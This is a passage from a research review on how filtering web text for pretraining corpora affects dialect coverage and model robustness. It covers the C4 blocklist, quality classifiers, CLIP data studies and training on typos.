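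The real C4 is much more lopsided than this example. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents are in White-aligned English, 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English. The removal rates imply that the blocklist lowered the effective number of dialects only from about 1.13 to 1.12. By that measure, the blocklist barely affected diversity. But if a model learns to read a dialect mainly from text in that dialect, the 42% removal rate is the figure that matters.

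Much of what the blocklist removed wasn't obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers also read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual.

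However, the blocklist accounts for only about 3% of the tokens that C4's filters removed. The original crawl contained 1.4 trillion tokens of English text, which C4's other rules reduced to 198 billion and the blocklist then reduced to 156 billion. Dodge and colleagues didn't break down the tokens removed by the other rules by dialect.

One of C4's other rules drops every line that doesn't end in a terminal punctuation mark, such as a full stop or question mark. It would remove a sensible forum post by a careless typist who leaves out this punctuation. It also removes menus and buttons, which is presumably why it exists. The audit doesn't show how much of each kind of text it removes.

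### What quality classifiers prefer

A quality classifier has no list of forbidden words, so it is harder to tell which kinds of text it scores highly. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Because each school's address is known, they could compare the scores with census data for the area.

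Topic affected the score more than style did. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

The classifier also gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. These effects were modest. With other factors held equal, a school in a wholly rural county scored 6.9 points lower than one in a wholly urban county, and school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. But strict filtering magnifies small differences in score. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, with alpha at 9, an article with a score of 0.30 is 44% more likely to be kept than one with a score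 of 0.23.

Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an exam for people whose first language isn't English. The correlation between the examiners' marks and the classifier's scores was only 0.12, which suggests that the classifier doesn't strongly penalize faulty English. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged roughly 0.74, while essays on the baseline question averaged about 0.06. At alpha 9, a document with a score of 0.74 is nearly 50 times as likely to be kept as one with a score of 0.06.

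This classifier seems to select by subject much more than by correctness, and is apparently more likely to keep a misspelled essay about advertising than a flawless one about a group holiday. This counts against the idea that quality filters mainly remove errors, though not conclusively, because examiners mark an essay's reasoning and organization as well as its English.

Other classifiers give high scores to other subjects. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that have a page where the owners describe themselves. They used these pages to infer each site's topic, the owner's occupation and country, and whether the owner was a person or an organization. They then picked another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it: four quality classifiers with different reference corpora, a small language model trained on Wikipedia, the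 Gopher rules, and four language identifiers.

For filters that score pages, the researchers measured which topics would have the largest share of their pages kept if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, and which would have the largest share removed if a developer removed only the bottom 10%. A filter with no preference among topics would keep 10% of each topic's pages in the first case and remove 10% in the second.

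| Text the filter treats as good | Kept most often in the top 10% | Removed most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia (classifier) | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |
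| Wikipedia (language model) | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

Even the two filters that use Wikipedia disagreed, with a correlation of 0.38 between their rankings of topics. "Quality" therefore means different things in different pipelines, and a kind of text that one developer discards may survive in another's corpus. (In Gao's 2021 experiment, book-like and medical text declined under strict filtering.)

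Lucy and colleagues found that the filters favoured individuals' pages over organizations', although they had expected the reverse because organizations can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the topic was the same. Organizations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, with more symbols and numbers. This is some evidence against the idea that filters keep corporate prose and remove ordinary people's writing, but someone who maintains a personal website probably writes more carefully than someone typing a quick question to a chatbot.

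Language identifiers, which seem the most neutral of these filters, had a strong regional bias. The identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a website in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages did mix languages, but the identifiers misclassified others as non-English because of foreign names or products. Topic explains part of the gap, since many of the Asian sites sold industrial equipment, but the identifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores of any region when topic was held constant.

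These figures probably understate the losses. Lucy and colleagues began with pages that one language identifier had rated as more likely English than not, so the least standard English may already have been missing. They also tested each filter alone, whereas developers run several in a row.

### Filters for harmful text

Filters meant to remove harmful text differ from one another as much as quality filters do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) counted mentions of people rather than authors or dialects. They found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each of five samples from a 2024 crawl, looked up each person's gender and origin, and ran seven filters on the samples.

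When applied to single sentences instead of whole pages, C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The gap was similar for women and men from formerly colonized countries, at 3.0% and 1.6%. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but wasn't among the most common in the unfiltered text. Some removals were mistakes, since another list, intended for hate speech, often matched "married to".

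The two quality classifiers in the comparison had the opposite bias and discarded far more. The one trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. The one trained on Wikipedia removed 15.1% and 12.7%. The Wikipedia classifier also kept over 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, so filtering for quality is a poor way to remove harmful text.

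The harm filters also disagree on what is harmful. The classifier used for The Pile flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by the classifier that cleaned the Dolma corpus. It would therefore be a mistake to apply C4's 42% to other corpora, because that figure comes from applying one list of words to whole pages.

### Errors and caricature in the dialect counts

Dodge's figures also depend on a classifier trained on tweets rather than web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same classifier to 12 pretraining corpora, then had three native speakers of African American English read a sample of the documents it flagged in C4. The readers saw features of the dialect in 44.7% of documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%, where it should have been most reliable. Many of the rest were lists of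 search terms or the names of rappers.

Some of the text that did contain such features was caricature. The readers thought 51% of it was unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that 51% didn't seem to come from a human at all, and the rest included companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out of C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are a real use of the dialect but not how most people phrase a question. The readers also judged 24.5% of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but they agreed with one another no better than chance on this.

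Because of these errors, the blocklist may have removed less than 42% of real African American English, if it mostly caught spam full of rappers' names and obscene search terms, or more, if it mostly let such spam through. Independent evidence supports at least the direction of the effect. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as "he running" for "he is running", and all of them were rarer after filtering.

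They also tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American and White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the documents in African American English lower average scores. The scores were standardized, so they show which group a filter rates higher but not how many documents it would remove. The documents also came from the range above 80%, where readers of the C4 sample had found the dialect in fewer than a third of cases.

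That mislabelling may explain why two of the three exceptions were filters trained to favour Wikipedia, which one would not expect to favour a spoken dialect. Lucy and colleagues found that Wikipedia-based filters rate pages about music highly. If many of the "African American" documents were really lists of musicians, those filters may have been responding to the topic rather than the dialect.

Counts for whole corpora suggest that African American English was scarce before any quality filter ran. The classifier assigned 0.18% of documents to the dialect in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered crawl, and 0.01% in DCLM-Baseline, whose pipeline keeps about 2% of Common Crawl's tokens. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb, a general corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is selected for educational value. The more strictly filtered corpora have smaller shares, although the corpora also differ in their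 sources. Even an unfiltered corpus would contain little of the dialect, because people mostly speak it and transcripts of ordinary conversation are rare online. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

### From lost text to a less robust model

Filters clearly change the balance of a corpus, and some kinds of text lose several times as much as others. Dodge and colleagues write that, as a direct consequence, models "will perform poorly" on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train a model to test this. The other audits also compare documents rather than models trained with and without a filter, so they don't show whether filtering makes a model worse.

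The prediction could be wrong, because after blocklist filtering C4 still contains about 280,000 documents that the classifier assigns to African American English. Even if most are mislabelled, tens of thousands of documents may be enough for a model to learn a grammar that differs from standard English in a limited number of ways. But lost documents are harder to replace in a rare dialect, so the prediction could also be right. Testing models trained with and without the blocklist on Multi-VALUE's rewritten questions would help to show whether it is.

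## Whether more diverse training data makes models more robust

The second premise of the argument against filtering is that models need varied training data to be robust. Removing a dialect or a genre makes a model less robust only if this is true. The early evidence for it comes from comparing language models that differ in several ways at once. The better-controlled experiments used models that match pictures with captions. They tested these models on unfamiliar kinds of picture, which are closer to unfamiliar genres than to typing errors.

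### Early comparisons of language models

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested 13 models on seven datasets. For each dataset, they trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. For example, they trained models to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using short reviews by critics, then tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers. They also split restaurant reviews by cuisine, product reviews by type of product, and news stories by outlet.

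Some of the models were built on word2vec or GloVe, two older methods that represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Others, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The transformers were much more robust to the unfamiliar text. On a test of judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, the score of an older type of network fell by over 35% on the unfamiliar text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

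RoBERTa also lost less accuracy than BERT Large, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that more diverse pretraining data can make a model more robust. One pair of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. They point out that RoBERTa trained on more data, but they describe such data as "larger and more diverse" without separating the two. RoBERTa also trained for more steps. Any of these differences could explain the result. Model size probably doesn't, since larger versions of BERT lost about as much accuracy on unfamiliar text as smaller ones.

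Some evidence suggests that the quantity of training data isn't the whole explanation. GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from only about 3 billion, yet the models built on GloVe were less robust. But diversity isn't the only other possible explanation. GloVe gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, so the network built on top has to learn how words combine from the much smaller task dataset.

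In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) compared the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa with a network that had the same structure but random parameters. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent each input word, choosing the most disruptive changes they could find, and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. It moved least in RoBERTa and most in the random network. They attribute the difference between RoBERTa and BERT to RoBERTa's larger number of training samples and updates, and don't mention diversity.

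They also suspect that part of the robustness comes from the training task. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words, so their input is damaged during pretraining. Models such as GPT-3 instead learn to predict the next token from intact text.

A model can also become more robust without any new sources of data. Yi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures, and then trained it again on versions of the same pictures altered to cause errors. Average accuracy on badly corrupted pictures rose from 57.8% to 71.0%, but accuracy on foggy ones fell from 67.0% to 51.1%. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 95%.

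Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) report a dissenting result in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*. They flipped between 30% and 90% of the training labels in two sets of film reviews, marking many good reviews as bad, and ranked ten models by how steady their accuracy remained. BERT Base ranked above RoBERTa Large, even though RoBERTa had been trained on more text, and more varied text.

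This is weak evidence about damaged input, because the reviews themselves were intact. Mishra and colleagues tested something closer to tolerance of training noise. Their ranking also depends on an odd score, which divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the resulting change in accuracy and averages the result over several steps. A single step with almost no change in accuracy can dominate the average. One word2vec model lost only 0.23 points when 30% of labels were flipped, which gives 30 / 0.23, or about 130. The same step gives 2.7 for BERT Base, which lost 11.0 points, and 4.8 for RoBERTa Large, which lost 6.2. RoBERTa was therefore more robust than BERT Base on that step, so BERT Base's advantage must come from the steps with more flipped labels.

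### Varying diversity on its own

These comparisons are now mostly of historical interest, since BERT and RoBERTa don't generate text and nobody could vary the diversity of their training data separately. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) varied it separately in *Facts in Stats*, using small generative transformers and an artificial language. Each training sequence had 50 tokens. Most were background tokens generated by one of ten templates, and two formed one of 100 "facts", pairs of tokens that always belong together.

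The researchers varied how many of ten templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine. All the facts and templates were present at every setting, and every model trained for the same number of steps, so only the combinations of fact and template changed. The researchers then tested whether the model could complete a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact. The equivalent in English would be reading that Paris is the capital of France only in encyclopedias and then having to recall it in a forum post.

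All the models eventually learned the facts in familiar templates, though more diversity often slowed this. With very low diversity, models could fail on unfamiliar templates no matter how much longer they trained. When the templates had different background patterns and each fact appeared in fewer than three of them, long training also worsened the model's predictions of the background in unfamiliar combinations. High diversity worked best with enough training, but an intermediate level did better when training was short.

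When Behnia and colleagues gave a low-diversity model both the input and the output layer of a model trained on diverse data, its remaining layers could learn to generalize better from the same low-diversity sequences. The low-diversity models were therefore capable of this, but the lack of variety had led training to a poor solution.

This is direct evidence that more diverse training data can make models more robust, at least when they have to recall familiar facts in unfamiliar settings. But the harm occurred mostly when diversity was low, and a filtered web corpus may be far more diverse than that, since common facts still appear there in many settings. Rare facts are at greater risk. The artificial language is also very simple, with only three background tokens and nothing that resembles a misspelling.

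Results from training stages after pretraining are mixed. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more varied safety data helped models that monitor other models detect some unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, but didn't improve detection of others, or made it slightly worse.

### What made CLIP robust

The strongest evidence that training data determines robustness comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP can sort pictures into categories without further training by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It lost about six points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection process, while most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12.

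In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They judged each by its effect on effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
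|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Earlier experiments with random subsets | None |
| Captions during training | Training on the same pictures with captions or with category labels | None |
| Wording of the phrases used for classification | Over a hundred combinations of phrases and category names | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| The matching objective | Several related objectives, all trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
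| Choice of training pictures | Training on ImageNet or on a large collection from Flickr | Large |

To test whether captions make models more robust, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and category labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo site Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained one model to match these pictures with their captions and another to predict their labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet models, far less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with CLIP's language half raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

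The reverse experiment kept CLIP-like pictures but removed most of the language. A model first learned from only the pictures in YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photos. It then learned categories from the 1.7 million photos whose captions contained exactly one category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was also similar, so the pictures seem to matter much more than the captions.

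The evidence on dataset size is especially useful for studying filtering, because filtering both shrinks a dataset and changes the mix of data in it, while random sampling only shrinks it. According to Fang and colleagues, teams led by Taori and Miller found that models trained on random subsets were less accurate but had the same effective robustness. If a filtered dataset gives lower effective robustness than a random subset of the same size, the cause must be the kind of data removed.

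Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, explain this with a simplified mathematical model. It has two categories, and each example is a point in a space with many dimensions. The two categories lie in opposite directions from the centre, with random noise added. Learning amounts to estimating the direction that separates them. A test set has its own direction, and the closer it is to the training data's, the more accurate the classifier is. For a large dataset,

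accuracy = Φ(c × s × √n × k).

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the training and test directions, s measures how clear the test examples are compared with their noise, and n is the number of training examples. The constant k covers the noise in the training data, the number of dimensions and the training method. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. The clean and shifted tests share n and k, so these cancel when one compares the two:

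Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy), where slope = (c_shifted × s_shifted) / (c_clean × s_clean).

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and clean accuracy is 84.1%, which corresponds to a value of 1 on the normal curve. Shifted accuracy then corresponds to 0.5, or 69.1%. Four times as much data doubles √n, so the values become 2 and 1. Clean accuracy rises to 97.7% and shifted accuracy to 84.1%, but the slope is still 0.5. Changing the slope requires changing the direction of the training data, which means training on different data.

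Fang and colleagues showed that the choice of training data affects robustness. They describe the better data as more diverse, but they didn't measure diversity or vary it on its own. Flickr photos also differ from ImageNet photos in many other ways.

### Why mixing sources need not help

If variety itself made models robust, training on two sources combined should produce a more robust model than training on either source alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with six collections of captioned pictures from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock photo site Shutterstock and two sets of general web pages. Each collection had between 5 and 15 million examples.

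No source was best on every test. Shutterstock pictures gave the best results on sketches, while those from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on household objects photographed from odd angles. All six sources gave nearly the same results on ImageNetV2. Careful curation didn't guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia's pictures didn't consistently beat those from sources with minimal filtering.

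The researchers then trained on 7.5 million examples from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a web collection, and compared the result with training on 15 million from either source alone. The mixture's effective robustness was between that of the two sources. The same was true when they used all 30 million examples, and changing the proportions moved the result smoothly from one source's line to the other's. The mathematical model predicts this because the direction of a mixture lies between the directions of its parts.

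Adding Flickr photos to LAION produced a mixture with more kinds of picture than LAION alone, but it reduced LAION's advantage on a test where LAION did better. This counts against a simple rule that more variety is better. Performance on a given test depends on how much of the training data helps with that test.

Mixing sources can still be sensible. Suppose one source gives 6 points of effective robustness on sketches and none on odd angles, and another does the reverse. An even mixture might give about 3 points on each. Although that is worse than the better source on each test, a developer who doesn't know what users will submit may prefer it. Developers of general-purpose language models are in that position, so the result is a weaker objection to diversity for them than for developers of single-purpose models.

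The same mathematics suggests that filtering can make a model more robust. Suppose a developer has a model that is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data would be, and uses it to filter that data, favouring the examples that agree with it most. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model trained on the filtered data will be more robust than one trained on all the data, but not more robust than the filter.

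LAION's developers did something similar when they used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't match their captions well. A later version, LAION-5B, contains 5 billion pairs selected from about 50 billion pictures. Models trained on LAION have performed about as well as OpenAI's, so keeping only a small share of a web crawl doesn't rule out robustness. But Nguyen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that CLIP met the condition of their proof. Showing this would require a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

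Text quality classifiers may not meet that condition. CLIP was already known to be robust when LAION's developers used it to filter their data. The reconstructed GPT-3 filter scored pages about elections higher than pages about food, which has no obvious connection to robustness.

### General robustness or familiarity

Diverse training data could make a model more robust in two ways. The model might learn something general that helps it handle kinds of data it has never seen, or the training data might include the kinds that appear in the test. In the second case, filtering could remove much of the data's variety without making the model less robust, as long as it kept those kinds.

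Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by filtering out one broad kind of picture. They labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers. They then sorted a deduplicated, 200-million-picture version of LAION, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the pictures assigned to a group belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images (about 28% of the collection) and 16 million renditions (about 8%).

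A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did noticeably worse on renditions than ordinary CLIP models, so much of CLIP's success with sketches and paintings came from training on them. An earlier experiment had removed only the training pictures that closely resembled those in the tests, and CLIP still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions, so the model had still trained on many of them.

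Of the image experiments, this one is the closest to filtering out a genre or a dialect, and it supports the concern that a model will then do badly on what was removed. It gives less support to the idea that variety makes a model robust in general, because the 57 million natural images showed varied objects and scenes, and that variety did not make up for the missing renditions.

A criticism of effective robustness supports the same conclusion. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers usually predict a model's accuracy under distribution shift from its accuracy on ImageNet, even if it was trained on something else. A model trained on Flickr photos does relatively badly on ImageNet, so its predicted accuracy is low and easy to beat, which makes the model look robust. When Shi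 and colleagues instead based the predictions on a test set made from the Flickr photos, models trained on ImageNet mostly looked more robust.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each source of training data:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_1(f), acc_2(f))

The baseline β is now a plane, rather than a line, fitted to many models. With ImageNet as the only ordinary test, models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points, which fell to 0.00 when a LAION test was added. For models trained on Flickr photos, the average fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. The plane also fitted much better than the line. In the comparison with LAION, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on a test of renditions, while ImageNet and LAION accuracy together explained 98%.

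The training data still made a difference. Models trained on LAION classified more sketches correctly than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. But LAION contains many renditions, so a model's accuracy on the LAION test probably already reflects some of what it learned from them, and adjusting for that accuracy removes this benefit from the score. These models seem to be better at the kinds of picture in their training data, but gain little general robustness. Some larger models kept part of their advantage. On the test of renditions, publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION were still 7.5 points above the prediction, down from 39.8 when ImageNet was the only ordinary test used.

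In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) confirmed that CLIP models trained on large web collections were more robust to shifts away from ImageNet than those trained on ImageNet-Captions. They also estimated how many distinct concepts each model represented. Both groups represented many, even though the ImageNet-Captions models weren't robust. Representing many concepts therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model robust.

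### How far this carries over to text

The CLIP experiments used natural distribution shifts, such as sketches or objects seen from odd angles. Fang's and Nguyen's teams deliberately left out synthetic corruptions such as the blur and noise in ImageNet-C. Taori and colleagues had found only a weak correlation between robustness to artificial corruption and robustness to ImageNetV2, so data that helps with sketches may not help with blur. Shi and colleagues add that ordinary accuracy doesn't predict accuracy well under some corruptions, which makes effective robustness hard to interpret in those cases.

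The results therefore apply best to genres and dialects. They also fit the earlier finding that quality filtering made language models worse at predicting program code. Someone who wants a model to understand Singapore English should probably include Singapore English in the corpus, because other kinds of variety are a poor substitute.

Fang and colleagues also report results on ImageNet-Captions with and without a filter that kept only pictures with English captions. The filter kept more pictures when the captions included more text, so the results give a small test of filtering at three strengths. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the filter, then with it.

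| Caption text | Share of pictures kept | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy as a share of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 43% | 26.2%, 15.7% | 20.7%, 12.2% | 79%, 78% |
| Title and description | 68% | 27.8%, 21.9% | 21.6%, 16.5% | 78%, 75% |
| Title, description and tags | 79% | 31.5%, 26.5% | 24.0%, 20.3% | 76%, 77% |

The filter lowered accuracy on both tests by similar proportions. That is roughly what one would expect from removing data at random, and Fang and colleagues also attribute the drop to the loss of data. But the filter selected for English, not quality, and these models were weak, so the results only illustrate how a filter can do harm just by shrinking the dataset. A developer with far more text than the model can train on could avoid that harm.

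The criticism by Shi and colleagues applies directly to experiments on text. Suppose one language model trains on edited prose and another on unfiltered forum posts, and the clean test consists of carefully written exam questions. The second model may do worse on the exam because the style is unfamiliar. Its predicted accuracy on misspelled questions will then be low, so it may beat the prediction and look robust. A fair comparison would also need a clean test in the style of the forum posts, with correct spelling.

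The blur in ImageNet-C pictures is added by a computer, whereas people make typing errors themselves and post them online, so a training corpus can contain or lack misspelled text. If robustness depends on familiarity, training on misspelled text should help a model with misspelled questions much more than training on a wider range of correctly spelled topics would. Testing this would require changing the spelling in the training text while keeping the topics the same.

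## Whether errors in the training text protect against errors in the input

If reading "definately" in training helps a model understand it in a question, then a filter that removes careless writing could make the model less robust even if it keeps every topic and genre. Researchers have tested this mostly by adding errors to clean text, which is easier than removing real errors from web text. Training on errors often helps, but a small amount late in training can be enough, so a model may not need to have read the errors that a filter removed.

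### How a model reads a misspelled word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. Most common words are single tokens, but a typo can break one into pieces. In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) give the example of "apple", which is one token, and "applle", which becomes "app", "l" and "le".

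The model can recover the word in two ways. It may have been trained on sentences where "applle" appeared in place of "apple", and learned that the three pieces mean the same thing as "apple". Or it can infer the word from the rest of the sentence and from what it has learned about spelling. Models do learn some spelling. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) starts from the finding that models encode information about the characters in their tokens, although nobody supplies it explicitly. Only the first way requires that particular error to have appeared in the training text.

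Strict filtering might not remove all the examples of a common misspelling. Suppose "definately" occurs once in every ten million words of a crawl of five trillion words, or 500,000 times. A filter that keeps 2% of the text, and halves the rate of this misspelling in what it keeps, leaves 5,000 examples, which may well be enough for a model to learn the misspelling. The same filter would reduce a typing slip that occurs 100 times in the crawl to a single example, but a model probably wouldn't have learned much from 100 examples in five trillion words anyway. Filtering should therefore matter most for errors that are neither very common nor very rare.

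Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that deal with typos. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words. "Young" might become "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg".

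The unusual split could confuse a model even without the wrong letter. The researchers therefore made a third version with correct spelling but a similar split, such as "y" and "oung". They then measured the activation (the strength of the output) of each neuron, a single unit in the model's network, and calculated

typo score = activation with typos − the larger of (activation with clean text, activation with split text),

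using averages over many definitions. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. To find out what these neurons do, they switched them off in three Gemma 2 models, and separately switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo.

| Model | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
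|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 100%, 86% | 98%, 87% | 84%, 73% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100%, 93% | 99%, 96% | 93%, 90% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100%, 95% | 98%, 94% | 96%, 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons made the models worse at reading typos, but it hurt performance on clean text at least as much, so these neurons are evidently not a separate spelling corrector. Tsuji and colleagues think that they also process grammar and word forms in general. The method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo merely disturbs.

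They also examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. The heads that responded most distinctively to typos spread their attention over the whole context. In the two larger models, switching off these heads did less harm than switching off random ones.

These results fit the case for filtering fairly well. If a model processes misspelled words with much the same neurons as correct ones, then training that improves its handling of correct text should also improve its handling of typos. But the experiment doesn't show where the ability to handle typos came from, because all these models were presumably pretrained on text with plenty of typos, and nobody compared them with models that weren't.

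### Adding typos to translation data

Some of the first good evidence that errors in the training text help came from machine translation. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained models to translate German, French and Czech into English. In one version of the training text, they changed each word with a probability of 40%, by deleting, inserting or substituting a letter or by swapping two letters. They tested the models on sentences with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history or, for Czech, from corrected essays.

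The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. In each pair, the first score is for the model trained on clean text and the second is for the model trained on text with typos.

| Source language | Clean test text | Test text with real misspellings | Share of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2, 33.5 | 12.5, 23.3 | 39% |
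| French | 39.6, 39.9 | 11.5, 19.4 | 54% |
| Czech | 27.5, 27.1 | 16.6, 18.9 | 25% |

Training with typos recovered half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, and made little difference on clean text. The training typos were random, so the models must have learned something more general than a list of common misspellings. The benefit was smaller at realistic error rates, with a gain of only 0.2 points when about 2% of German words were misspelled.

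The benefit depended on the kind of typo. In German, training with deletions alone raised the score on the most heavily misspelled text by 4.9 points, while training with substitutions alone lowered it by 0.5. Karpukhin and colleagues think deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between the letters of a word. Belinkov and Bisk's artificial noise, which had given no protection against real errors, included neither deletions nor insertions.

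Training with typos didn't consistently help on posts from Reddit. It lowered the score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and raised it from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues call this result preliminary. They plausibly attribute it to the kind of noise in the posts, which differed from edited text mainly in new words and names, borrowings from other languages, grammar and emoticons, and didn't contain especially many spelling errors. Training a model to ignore missing letters doesn't teach it that "catho" is short for "catholique".

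Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, had more success with real users' writing. They used collections of corrected texts, which included informal web discussions and essays by schoolchildren and language learners. They estimated how often people leave out accents, misspell words, confuse endings or get the punctuation wrong, and then added errors to their training text at similar rates.

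The test for Czech-to-English translation consisted of 2,223 sentences that people had typed into a translation website. A model trained on clean text scored 43.3 on the original sentences and 50.9 after someone had corrected them by hand, so the errors lowered the score by 7.6 points. Training on text with errors raised the score on the originals to 47.0, which recovers about half of the loss, and lowered the score on the corrected sentences by only 0.4. Running an automatic grammar corrector before translation recovered just 0.8 points. The corrector worked better than training on text with errors for tasks with little training data, such as recognizing names.

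These results come from errors that researchers added in large amounts. Karpukhin's team damaged up to 40% of the training words. A filter can remove only the errors that people make, and not all of them, so its effect on typo tolerance should be much smaller than the difference between the two models in the table.

### Adding noise early or late

Filtering affects pretraining, but developers also train models afterwards. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) compares noise at the two stages. The model tested was BERT, which is a reasonable stand-in for a model trained on edited prose because it learned from books and Wikipedia.

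They continued BERT's pretraining for 9,500 steps on the same kind of text, with misspellings at a rate of 5%. Then they fine-tuned it, training it further on a small dataset, to understand requests such as "play a song by Bob Dylan". This task included slot labelling, in which the model marks the words that name the artist. In another version, they left the pretraining unchanged and added misspellings at a rate of 20% during fine-tuning.

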